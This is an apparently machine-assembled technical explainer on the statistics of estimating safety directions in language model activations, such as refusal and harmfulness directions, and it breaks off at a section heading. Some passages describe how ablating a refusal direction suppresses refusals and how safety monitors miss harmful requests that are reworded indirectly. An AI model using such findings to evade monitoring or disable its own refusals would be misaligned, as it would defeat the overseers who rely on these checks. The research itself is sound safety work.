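# How reliably safety-relevant directions and subspaces in language model activations can be estimated from limited prompts

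## Safety directions and how they are estimated from contrasting prompts

A safety direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states that researchers associate with a safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest and comparing the resulting internal states. The prompt sets contain a few dozen to a few hundred prompts, while each internal state has thousands of coordinates. Anyone who relies on such a direction to monitor or change a model therefore needs to know how much the estimate would differ if it came from different prompts or a different part of the model.

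### Activations and the residual stream

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). Each layer takes linear projections of the vectors as input and adds its output to the vector at every token position, using information from that position and earlier ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

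Here, an activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, a vector x with d coordinates. In the models under study, d is typically 3,500 to 5,000. A 50-token prompt yields 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model, and the analyst has to choose which to use.

The additive design is one reason to expect that a behaviour might correspond to a direction. If a layer adds three times some unit vector v to the stream, a later layer can recover the three by taking a dot product with v, provided nothing else has contributed along v. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the entire space, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates are therefore not special, so it is more natural to look for directions.

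This idea is a specific form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states the hypothesis this way and cites evidence that includes directions for place and time and a direction that separates true from false statements across topics. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves the result for a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction, in which hidden yes-or-no concepts generate the text. This makes the hypothesis plausible but does not establish it for any particular behaviour in any particular network. There may also be more than one such hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of them that differ in which representations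 they count as the same.

Some features also seem to need more than one dimension. *Talking Heads* reports that two language models pass features from earlier to later layers through low-rank subspaces, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

### The two estimators

Write xᵢ⁺ for the activation on the i-th prompt that has the property (a harmful request, say) and xⱼ⁻ for the activation on the j-th prompt that lacks it. The difference in means is

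r = (1/n₊) Σᵢ xᵢ⁺ − (1/n₋) Σⱼ xⱼ⁻

where n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two sets. If the prompts come in n matched pairs, r is simply the average of the pairwise differences δᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻.

The second estimator stacks those differences as the rows of a matrix D, with n rows and d columns, and takes its singular value decomposition:

D = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The first, v₁, is the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (δᵢ · v)². The second maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The first k vectors span a subspace of rank k. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation after centring the data, which means subtracting the average row of D from every row.

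The two methods can give orthogonal directions. Suppose activations have three coordinates and four pairs give the differences (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0). The first coordinate might reflect harmfulness, which changes by the same amount in every pair, and the second might reflect topic, which changes more but in no consistent direction. The mean is (1, 0, 0) because the topic differences cancel. The leading singular vector is (0, 1, 0) because the squared differences sum to 36 along the second coordinate and 4 along the first. The subspace spanned by the first two singular vectors contains both directions.

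Researchers began using both estimators on language models, in roughly their present form, in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts with opposite meanings, such as love and hate, and added it to the model's activations on other text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied PCA to the differences within pairs, generally using 5 to 128 pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) took the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in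 each of 13 chat models. Removing the resulting direction suppressed refusals, and adding it induced them.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the estimators. They proved that the mean of the differences δ is the constant vector v that minimises the expected value of ‖δ − v‖², the squared error left after shifting each negative example by v. This holds because the expected error equals the variance of δ plus the squared distance from v to the mean of δ. They also observed that centred PCA can fail in the easiest case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because subtracting the mean leaves no variance and the first component is undefined. In their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering with the mean difference reached 90 per cent accuracy on refusal questions, against 64 per cent for PCA of differences.

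That criticism applies when every difference is taken in the same order, positive minus negative. Zou and colleagues paired their stimuli at random or reversed the sign of every other difference. This pushes the average difference towards zero and turns the contrast into variance, so centring removes little of it. Papers that report "PCA of differences" can therefore have computed different things.

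Researchers now use such directions mainly for monitoring, for steering, and for auditing the effects of training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of activation probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to detect misuse of Gemini models. The simplest probe takes the dot product of a learned weight vector with each token's activation and averages the results, which adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Steering replaces an activation x with x + αr, where r is the direction and α sets the strength. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes α, the layer and the token position before testing, and uses random vectors of equal length as controls. For auditing, *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*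 (2026) subtracts the base model's activations from those of the model after alignment training, on the same inputs, and examines the rank and main directions of the resulting matrix.

### Comparing directions and subspaces

The standard measure of agreement between two directions u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Singular vectors have an arbitrary sign, so for them only the absolute value matters. The measure assumes that ordinary Euclidean angles in activation space mean something. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* notes that the standard training objective does not determine the Euclidean inner product, and calls it surprising that Euclidean geometry nevertheless sometimes encodes meaning reasonably well.

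Two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096. If one unit vector is fixed and another is drawn uniformly at random, rotating both so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis makes their cosine the first coordinate of the random one. The d squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is exactly 1/d. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the angles, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution as the dimension grows, which implies that only about one random pair in twenty has a cosine beyond ±0.031 at d = 4,096. The largest cosine expected by chance grows with the number of directions compared. Among 160 random directions (5 token positions at each of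 32 layers, for instance), the closest pair will have a cosine of around 0.06.

A baseline of 0.016 is easy to beat because it assumes that every direction is equally likely, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If they varied evenly along 100 directions and not at all along the rest, two unrelated directions drawn from that variation would have a typical cosine of 0.1. A cosine of 0.3 between two estimates is therefore too high to explain by uniform chance, but it doesn't show that they share anything specific to safety.

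A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection matrix P = QQᵀ maps any activation to its component inside it. P is the same for every such basis, which matters because two analyses can return quite different singular vectors and still find the same plane.

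*Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) traces the principal angles between subspaces to the mathematician Camille Jordan in 1875 and defines them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Their cosines can be computed as the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces.

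In three dimensions, let the first plane be the floor, spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its projection matrix sets the third coordinate to zero, so (2, 3, 5) becomes (2, 3, 0). Let the second plane be a ramp that rises at 30 degrees from the floor, spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.866, 0.5). Then Q₁ᵀQ₂ has 1 and 0.866 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. The zero angle corresponds to the line where the ramp and floor meet. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) states that the number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection.

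One common summary is the average of the squared cosines, which is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 for the ramp and the floor. This is only about 0.21 above chance, because the expected average for two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions is k/d, or 0.667 for planes in three dimensions. For subspaces of rank 10 in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.0024.

### What "stable" can mean

A researcher who calls a direction stable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one lends little support to the other two.

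Sampling error is the variation that comes from drawing different prompts from the same population, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In an early example, Zou and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from 50 science questions, repeated this 15 times with different random questions, and tested each direction on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For Llama 2 13B Chat, accuracy averaged 49.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.6 points when they chose the layer using a small validation set. With the best-performing layer, the standard deviation fell to 1.6 points. Much of the spread therefore seems to have come from the choice of layer, although picking the best layer after the fact also narrows the spread. On other benchmarks, they warn that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average because the sampled prompts happen to share a superficial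 feature that the first principal component picks up, like the topic coordinate in the four-pair example. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how much the direction varies, since two different directions can classify equally well.

Collecting more prompts does not remove differences between the populations they come from, such as differences in dataset, topic or format. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and more short inputs would probably not fix this. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed one difference in means from several datasets of rule violations and unsafe content, then tested it on a dataset left out of the calculation. The average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.728, where 0.5 is chance.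 When they left out a whole family of datasets, either all the safety data or all the regulatory data, AUROC across families dropped to 0.55 and 0.48. Sampling error alone is a poor explanation for that drop, because the same procedure had worked within each family.

The remaining source of variation is the analyst's choice of layer, token position and rank. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations on refusal questions suddenly began to separate by behaviour at layer 10, and that steering was most effective around layer 13. Token position can matter as much. When Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint to prompts about how pleasant a scenario was, accuracy in the 7B model fell from 79.2 to 67.8 per cent with activations from the last token, but only from 76.5 to 74.6 per cent with activations from the word "happiness". The analyst also chooses how to format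 the prompts, and *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* points out that comparing an aligned model inside its chat template with a base model on raw text measures the effect of the template as well as that of alignment.

The layer and token position are often chosen using data too. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that performed best on validation sets of 32 prompts each. A resampling test that holds the chosen layer and position fixed will therefore understate how much the results of the whole procedure vary.

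A direction can pass all of these checks and still represent the wrong property. Sadhu and colleagues built a detector of regulatory violations from about ten labelled pairs per source, and it reached an AUROC of 0.952 on cases from 20 regulatory domains. Its accuracy stayed the same when they deleted the governing rule from the input or swapped it for another, so the direction represented something about the scenario rather than the rule. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a similar problem with harmfulness. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, and human annotators and language models checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 284 of the requests in plain wording but answered them in indirect wording. For these requests, the reading along the harmfulness direction was 2.4 standard deviations lower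 in the indirect version.

Adding more prompts of the same kind cannot reveal a confound, because every new prompt contains it too. In contrastive activation addition, for example, Panickssery and colleagues note that the activations always separate by whether the prompt ends in A or B. If the answer showing the target behaviour had always been A, the mean difference would have contained the letter as well as the behaviour, and more questions would only have made the estimate of that mixture more precise.

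## How many prompts a difference in means needs

Sampling error can be calculated in advance, unlike errors from the choice of dataset or layer. Its size depends on the number of prompts and on the noise ratio t, which measures the scatter of the activation differences relative to the length of their true mean. The number of coordinates d affects the error only by changing t.

### From one pair to the average of many

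Write the activation difference for pair i as δᵢ = μ + εᵢ. Here μ is the true mean difference, the average over an unlimited supply of pairs from the same population, and εᵢ is the amount by which pair i departs from it. The departures average zero and have a covariance matrix Σ (a matrix here, not a summation sign). Its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, which equals the expected squared length of ε. The noise ratio is

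t = Tr(Σ) / ‖μ‖²

At t = 10, a single pair's difference typically deviates from the true mean by √10, or about 3.2, times the mean's length.

Averaging n independent pairs gives μ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the mean of their departures from μ. The expected squared length of the sum of these departures is the sum of their expected squared lengths, because the cross terms average zero. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared length by n², so the expected squared length of ε̄ is Tr(Σ)/n, or (t/n)‖μ‖². This formula is exact for any distribution with a finite covariance matrix, as Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) note in their survey, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

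The angle depends on where ε̄ points. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, hardly any of it falls along μ, so μ and ε̄ are nearly perpendicular. They form the short sides of a right triangle whose long side is the estimate. The tangent of the angle between the estimate and the truth is then √(t/n), and its cosine is

cos(estimate, truth) ≈ 1/√(1 + t/n)

For two estimates from separate sets of n pairs, the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other as well as to μ. The dot product of the estimates is therefore about ‖μ‖², while each has a length of about ‖μ‖√(1 + t/n). Dividing gives

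cos(estimate 1, estimate 2) ≈ 1/(1 + t/n) = n/(n + t)

The cosine between two independent estimates is the square of either estimate's cosine to the true direction, so two noisy estimates agree with each other less well than either agrees with the true direction. The table gives the cosine between two independent estimates, with the cosine to the true direction in brackets.

| Noise ratio t | 32 pairs | 128 pairs | 500 pairs |
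|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.99 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| 10 | 0.76 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.99) |
| 100 | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.56 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.91) |

In the middle row, the angle between the estimated and true directions falls from 29 degrees with 32 pairs to 16 with 128 and 8 with 500. Halving a small angle takes four times as many prompts. An agreement of a requires n = t·a/(1 − a) pairs, which is 9t for an agreement of 0.9 and 99t for 0.99.

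The same ratio is used in research on neural network training, where the vectors being averaged are gradients (the directions in which to adjust the network's weights) from single training examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call it the simple noise scale and use it to predict how many examples are worth averaging before each update. Its average over training ranged from about 2 for a small image model to 24 million for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. Those numbers don't carry over to activations, but such a wide range is a reason to measure t rather than assume a value.

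### Conditions on the prompts and the noise

The formulas hold only if the prompts are independent and the noise is spread over many dimensions. The effective dimension D measures this spread. It is Tr(Σ) divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance along the noisiest direction. The component of ε̄ along μ, as a fraction of the length of μ, has a standard deviation of at most √(t/(nD)). For t = 10, n = 32 and D = 50, this bound is 0.08, which is small enough to ignore.

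When the noise is concentrated in a few directions, the formulas hold only on average. Suppose all of it lies along one line perpendicular to μ, with t = 10 and n = 32 as before, and two estimates each miss by one standard deviation. Their cosine is 1 if they miss on the same side and 0.52 if they miss on opposite sides. The predicted 0.76 is the average of these two values.

For two unpaired sets of n prompts, such as harmful requests and unrelated harmless ones, the errors of the two averages are independent, so their variances add. The numerator of t becomes Tr(Σ₊) + Tr(Σ₋), where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations in the two sets. If the sets differ in size, the squared error is Tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + Tr(Σ₋)/n₋, so enlarging only one set soon helps very little. With equal traces, 128 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts give about the same error as 227 of each. If the harmful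 set stays at 128, adding harmless prompts can never reduce the error below that of 256 of each.

Matched pairs can require far fewer prompts, because whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels in the subtraction. If both sets have covariance trace V and the activations within a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the trace for the differences is 2V(1 − 0.8) = 0.4V instead of 2V. That cuts t, and the number of prompts needed, to a fifth. The gain comes from how the prompts were written. Randomly re-pairing a fixed collection of prompts leaves the difference in means unchanged, but t computed from the new pairs would be five times too large.

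### What doubling the sample does

An analyst with 128 prompts cannot compare two independent estimates from 128 prompts each, but can split the set and compare two estimates from 64. Suppose their cosine, the split-half agreement, is r = n/(n + t), with n = 64. Doubling n gives 2n/(2n + t), and a little algebra expresses this without n or t:

2r/(1 + r) = [2n/(n + t)] / [(2n + t)/(n + t)] = 2n/(2n + t)

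This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, and here prompts take the place of test questions. At t = 10, halves of 64 prompts agree at 0.86, and the formula predicts 0.93 for two full sets of 128, which matches the table. The square root of that, 0.96, is the cosine between the full estimate and the truth. For a sample k times as large, the formula is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

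The raw split-half figure therefore understates the reliability of the direction the analyst will use. However, a poor split makes the correction unreliable, and the correction also assumes that any further prompts would resemble the existing ones.

### Reading the noise ratio from the data

Setting n = 1 in the first formula gives the typical cosine c between one pair's difference and the true mean, 1/√(1 + t). Solving for t gives

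t ≈ 1/c² − 1

so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a noise ratio of 3, one of 0.3 to about 10, and one of 0.1 to 99. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly this quantity, the mean cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector, to describe how well the vector represents its own training pairs.

The true mean is unknown, though, and the steering vector is an average that includes the very pair under comparison. Part of each pair's noise therefore appears on both sides. With n pairs, the cosine rises from 1/√(1 + t) to √((1 + t/n)/(1 + t)), and the correct inversion is

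t ≈ (1 − c²)/(c² − 1/n)

For a measured cosine of 0.3 and 32 pairs, this gives 15 rather than 10. If the differences had no common direction, the measured cosine would still be about 1/√n, or 0.18 for 32 pairs. Comparing the differences with one another avoids the problem, since the differences from two separate pairs have a typical cosine of 1/(1 + t).

Cosines discard the lengths of the differences, so they can miss a few very long ones. A direct estimate of t keeps the lengths, but it has a trap of its own. The obvious calculation divides the sample variance by the squared length of the sample mean, and that length includes leftover noise. With a true t of 100 and 32 pairs, the answer would come out at about 24. McCandlish and colleagues remove this bias by comparing squared lengths at two sample sizes. If A is the average squared length of the individual differences and B is the squared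 length of their mean, the method gives

‖μ‖² ≈ (nB − A)/(n − 1) and Tr(Σ) ≈ n(A − B)/(n − 1)

Each estimate is unbiased, although their ratio is biased. When the signal is weak, the first estimate is a small difference between large numbers and can be negative. If it is negative, the prompts provide no evidence that the two sets differ on average, and a direction computed from them should not be trusted.

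### Comparing a subset with the full set

A common way to show that few prompts are enough is to compute a direction from m pairs, compute another from all N, and report the cosine between them. The full set contains the subset, so the two errors overlap. The expected dot product of the errors is Tr(Σ)/N, which raises the dot product of the estimates to ‖μ‖²(1 + t/N). Dividing by the two lengths leaves

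cos(subset, full set) ≈ √((1 + t/N)/(1 + t/m))

The subset estimate's cosine with the true direction is 1/√(1 + t/m). Its cosine with the full-set estimate is higher by a factor of √(1 + t/N), because the two estimates share pairs. With t = 100, m = 64 and N = 128, the subset estimate has a cosine of 0.83 with the full-set estimate but only 0.62 with the true direction. Its cosine with an estimate from a separate set of 128 pairs would be 0.47.

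The score has a floor of √(m/N), which the formula gives when there is no true difference and t is infinite. Half of a collection of pure noise therefore agrees with the whole at 0.71. A curve of this score against m also reaches exactly 1 at m = N for any data, so flattening near its right-hand end is not evidence that the direction has converged. With only the published score q, an analyst can still recover the noise ratio from t ≈ (1 − q²)/(q²/m − 1/N), then calculate the agreement that independent prompts would have shown.

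### Prompts that share topics or templates

Researchers often write several prompts on each topic or fill one template many times. Prompts from the same topic tend to depart from the mean in the same direction, so their errors cancel less when averaged. Let ρ be the within-topic correlation, meaning the expected dot product of two departures from the same topic divided by Tr(Σ). With g prompts per topic, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The number of prompts that count is

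effective n = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

With four prompts per topic and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 128 prompts are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. At t = 10, the expected agreement between two such sets drops from 0.93 to 0.84. Writing more prompts on the same 32 topics would help only a little, because the effective number cannot exceed 32/0.5 = 64.

Grouping prompts by topic can also make a split-half test overstate reliability. If each half of the 128 prompts contains two prompts from every topic, the topic errors are identical in both halves and count as agreement, so the halves agree at 0.94. Keeping each topic within one half lowers this to 0.72, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to the correct 0.84 for the full set. The right split depends on how the direction will be used. Splitting every topic across both halves is appropriate if the direction will only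 be applied to those 32 topics, because they are then the whole population and their peculiarities are part of the true mean. Keeping topics whole is appropriate for a refusal direction meant to work on any harmful request, because the 32 topics are then only a sample.

### How far an unlucky sample can stray

The formulas so far describe a typical draw of prompts. A guarantee also has to cover unlucky draws. For normally distributed data, Lugosi and Mendelson give the standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − p for any number of samples:

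‖ε̄‖ ≤ √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(2 λ log(1/p)/n)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ and the logarithm is natural. The first term is the typical error from before. The second covers bad luck, and it contains λ instead of the trace because the length of a normally distributed vector fluctuates no more than the noisiest single direction allows. Dividing by ‖μ‖ turns the bound into a relative error:

‖ε̄‖/‖μ‖ ≤ √(t/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/p)/D))

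If this relative error e is below 1, the estimate lies inside a ball around μ that excludes the origin, and its cosine with μ is at least √(1 − e²). For t = 10, n = 128 and D = 50, the cosine is at least 0.93 in 95 per cent of draws, close to the typical 0.96. With D = 1, this lower bound falls to 0.27. An analyst therefore needs a rough idea of λ as well as t, and λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the covariance matrix rather than the mean.

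Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, explain why an average can be accurate even with fewer prompts than coordinates. If each of the d coordinates has variance 1, the squared error of an average over n prompts is d/n, so the average is useful only when n is well above d. If the trace of the covariance matrix stays bounded as d grows, the average can be accurate with n far below d.

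### Heavy tails and very large coordinates

Real activation differences are not normally distributed. If their distribution has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, the mean squared error is still Tr(Σ)/n, but large errors can be much more likely. Assuming only a finite covariance matrix, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error by √(Tr(Σ)/(np)) with probability at least 1 − p. At p = 0.05, this bound is 4.5 times the typical error. For t = 10 and 128 pairs, the bound on the relative error exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing about the direction. Guaranteeing the same cosine similarity as in the normal case, 0.93, would take about 1,400 pairs.

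A sample that misses rare outliers can understate the noise ratio t. Suppose ordinary pairs have t = 10, but one pair in 200 departs from the mean by 100 times the length of μ, in a random direction. About half of all samples of 128 pairs contain no such outlier, and their estimated direction has a cosine of 0.96 with the true one. With exactly one outlier, the cosine falls to about 0.77. The outliers raise the true noise ratio to 60, but an analyst whose sample contains none of them would measure 10.

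*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how a handful of coordinates in a transformer's activations reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude at a single token position and stay largely unchanged across inputs. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found coordinates above 100 in magnitude and more than 1,000 times the median for their token in 20 of 24 recent models. The largest in Qwen3-8B was 17,664, in a token whose median coordinate was about 3.

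A constant coordinate cancels in a difference in means, however large it is, but even small variation in a large coordinate can cause problems. If the coordinate in Qwen3-8B changed by 1 per cent from prompt to prompt, its standard deviation would be 177. The other 4,095 coordinates of that token have a combined length of roughly 300, assuming their values are close to normal. The one coordinate would then contribute at least a quarter of the total variance, and the effective dimension would fall below 4, which both raises t and weakens the guarantee. If the coordinate instead differs systematically between the two prompt sets, perhaps because their templates differ, every estimate points largely along that coordinate, and the estimates agree closely for a reason that has little to do with safety. Checking what share of the direction's squared length is in its few largest coordinates would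 reveal either problem. Measuring at a token position without massive activations avoids most of the trouble.

Statisticians have designed estimators that resist heavy tails, but their guarantees are of little use with a few hundred prompts. One approach is to split the data into blocks, average each block, and take a kind of median of the averages. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a bound for a simple version that is 20 times the typical error at p = 0.05, and it beats Chebyshev's bound for the plain mean only when p is below about one in a thousand. Their more elaborate "tournament" estimator has a bound of the same form as the one for normal data, for any distribution with a finite covariance matrix. But its constant is 960, so at t = 10 it needs over nine million pairs to guarantee anything about the direction. They chose the constants to keep the proof simple, and the real performance is surely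 better. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, analyse estimators that take less computation and give less weight to points far from an initial guess. In high dimensions, the bound for these estimators is still weaker than the one for normal data.

Anderson and Phillips found that robust estimators did not substantially improve on the plain average for clean data of moderate size. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested robust estimators on steering vectors from three models and six behaviours, using 800 training pairs and deliberately corrupting some of them. Most performed almost the same as the ordinary difference in means. One that prunes outliers often found none, which they attribute to non-normal activations and to having more dimensions than data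 points. The exception was Lee and Valiant's estimator, which down-weights distant points. It recovered most of the steering performance lost to corruption and had almost no effect when the data was clean.

The noise ratio accounts for part of what they saw. Swapping the labels of a fraction f of the pairs shrinks the true mean to (1 − 2f)μ without changing its direction, and changes the noise ratio from t to (t + 4f(1 − f))/(1 − 2f)². With a fifth of the labels wrong, a noise ratio of 10 rises to about 30. The cosine between the estimate and the truth then falls from 0.99 to 0.98 with 800 pairs, but from 0.87 to 0.72 with 32. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that mislabelling made the steering vector much shorter but hardly changed its angle. A robustness result from 800 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a direction computed from 32 is robust.

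Replacing some pairs with examples of a different behaviour did change the vector's direction, because it changed the true mean. In one case where the two behaviours had similar directions, the Lee–Valiant estimator made the estimate worse by treating the genuine examples as outliers. When Anderson and colleagues repeated the mislabelling test and one of the replacement tests with 8,068 training examples, the results varied much less between runs, but the corruption did about as much damage as before.

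## What perturbation theory guarantees for subspaces of several dimensions

The noise ratio predicts the error in a single averaged direction. A safety subspace of rank k is harder to assess, because its directions are eigenvectors of a matrix, and a small change in a matrix can change its eigenvectors a great deal. The right singular vectors of the stacked differences δ₁, …, δₙ are the eigenvectors of

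Â = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ

and each eigenvalue of Â is the average squared component of the differences along its eigenvector. As the number of prompts grows, Â approaches a fixed matrix A. Perturbation theory bounds the principal angles between the leading eigenvectors of Â and those of A, using two quantities. One is ‖E‖, the size of the error E = Â − A, which is the length of the longest vector that E can produce from a unit vector. The other is the spectral gap Δ = λₖ − λₖ₊₁, where λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of A.

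### Why a small gap lets a small error rotate the subspace

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let A have a and b on its diagonal, with a > b, and zeros elsewhere, so that its leading eigenvector is the first axis. Suppose the error adds e to both off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector of Â is then the unit vector (cos θ, sin θ) that maximises

a cos²θ + b sin²θ + 2e sin θ cos θ

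Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b)

With e = 0.5, the eigenvector turns by 3.2 degrees if the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, but by 22.5 degrees if they are 10 and 9. When the eigenvalues are close, the data vary almost equally in every direction of the plane, so a small error determines which direction has the largest estimated variance.

Eigenvalues are much more stable than eigenvectors, since Weyl's inequality guarantees that none of them moves by more than ‖E‖. The lecture notes *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* give an example with true eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, where the error turns both eigenvectors by 45 degrees but leaves both eigenvalues unchanged. This works for any c, however small. An analyst who resamples the prompts and gets the same eigenvalues each time therefore does not yet have evidence that the directions are stable.

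Errors on the diagonal can change the leading eigenvector more. An error of 0.6 in each eigenvalue, just over half the gap, can turn 10 and 9 into 9.4 and 9.6. The two directions then swap order, and the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees.

Only directions with similar eigenvalues mix in this way. With eigenvalues of 10, 9.9 and 1, the first two eigenvectors can rotate freely within their plane, but the plane hardly moves. Comparing individual singular vectors between two prompt sets could suggest a failure to replicate even when the rank-2 subspace replicates well.

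### The bounds of Davis and Kahan, Wedin, and Yu, Wang and Samworth

Chandler Davis and William Kahan published their full theorem in 1970, a year after a short paper on the same problem (Davis and Kahan (1969), *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces*). Let Θ be the largest principal angle between the span of the first k eigenvectors of A and the span of the first k eigenvectors of Â, and let λ̂ₖ be the k-th eigenvalue of Â. If λ̂ₖ is larger than λₖ₊₁, then

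sin Θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λ̂ₖ − λₖ₊₁)

Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, extended the theorem to rectangular matrices in 1972. If two matrices differ by T, and the k-th singular value σ̂ₖ of one exceeds the next singular value σₖ₊₁ of the other, then

sin Θ ≤ ‖T‖ / (σ̂ₖ − σₖ₊₁)

for the left and the right singular vectors alike. This version suits comparisons in which the rows of the two matrices correspond, such as the same prompts with and without a chat template. Two sets of different prompts have no such correspondence, so for resampled prompts the Davis–Kahan theorem, applied to Â, is the right tool.

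Both denominators mix an estimated value with a true one, so a user of either theorem has to show separately that the two stay apart. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed this inconvenience at the cost of a factor of 2. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses their result in this form:

sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

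Yu and colleagues originally bounded all k angles together. Their bound implies that the average squared cosine between the two subspaces is at least 1 − 4‖E‖²/Δ², or 0.96 when the error is a tenth of the gap.

The proof for a single direction is short and follows an outline by Wang in *Variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem*. Let v and v̂ be the leading eigenvectors of A and Â, at an angle θ, and let w be the part of v̂ perpendicular to v, which has length sin θ. The matrix λ₁I − A, where I is the identity matrix, sends v to zero and stretches any vector perpendicular to v by at least λ₁ − λ₂. Therefore

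‖(λ₁I − A)v̂‖ = ‖(λ₁I − A)w‖ ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂) sin θ

Since Âv̂ = λ̂₁v̂, the same vector equals (λ₁ − λ̂₁)v̂ + Ev̂. Both terms have length at most ‖E‖, the first by Weyl's inequality. So (λ₁ − λ₂) sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖, and dividing by the gap gives the bound.

The factor of 2 is the best possible in general. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the true eigenvalues are 3 for the directions to keep and 1 for the rest, while the estimates are slightly below 2 for the directions to keep and exactly 2 for the rest. The estimated subspace is then perpendicular to the true one, even though the error is just over 1, or just over half the gap.

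### How many prompts the guarantee requires

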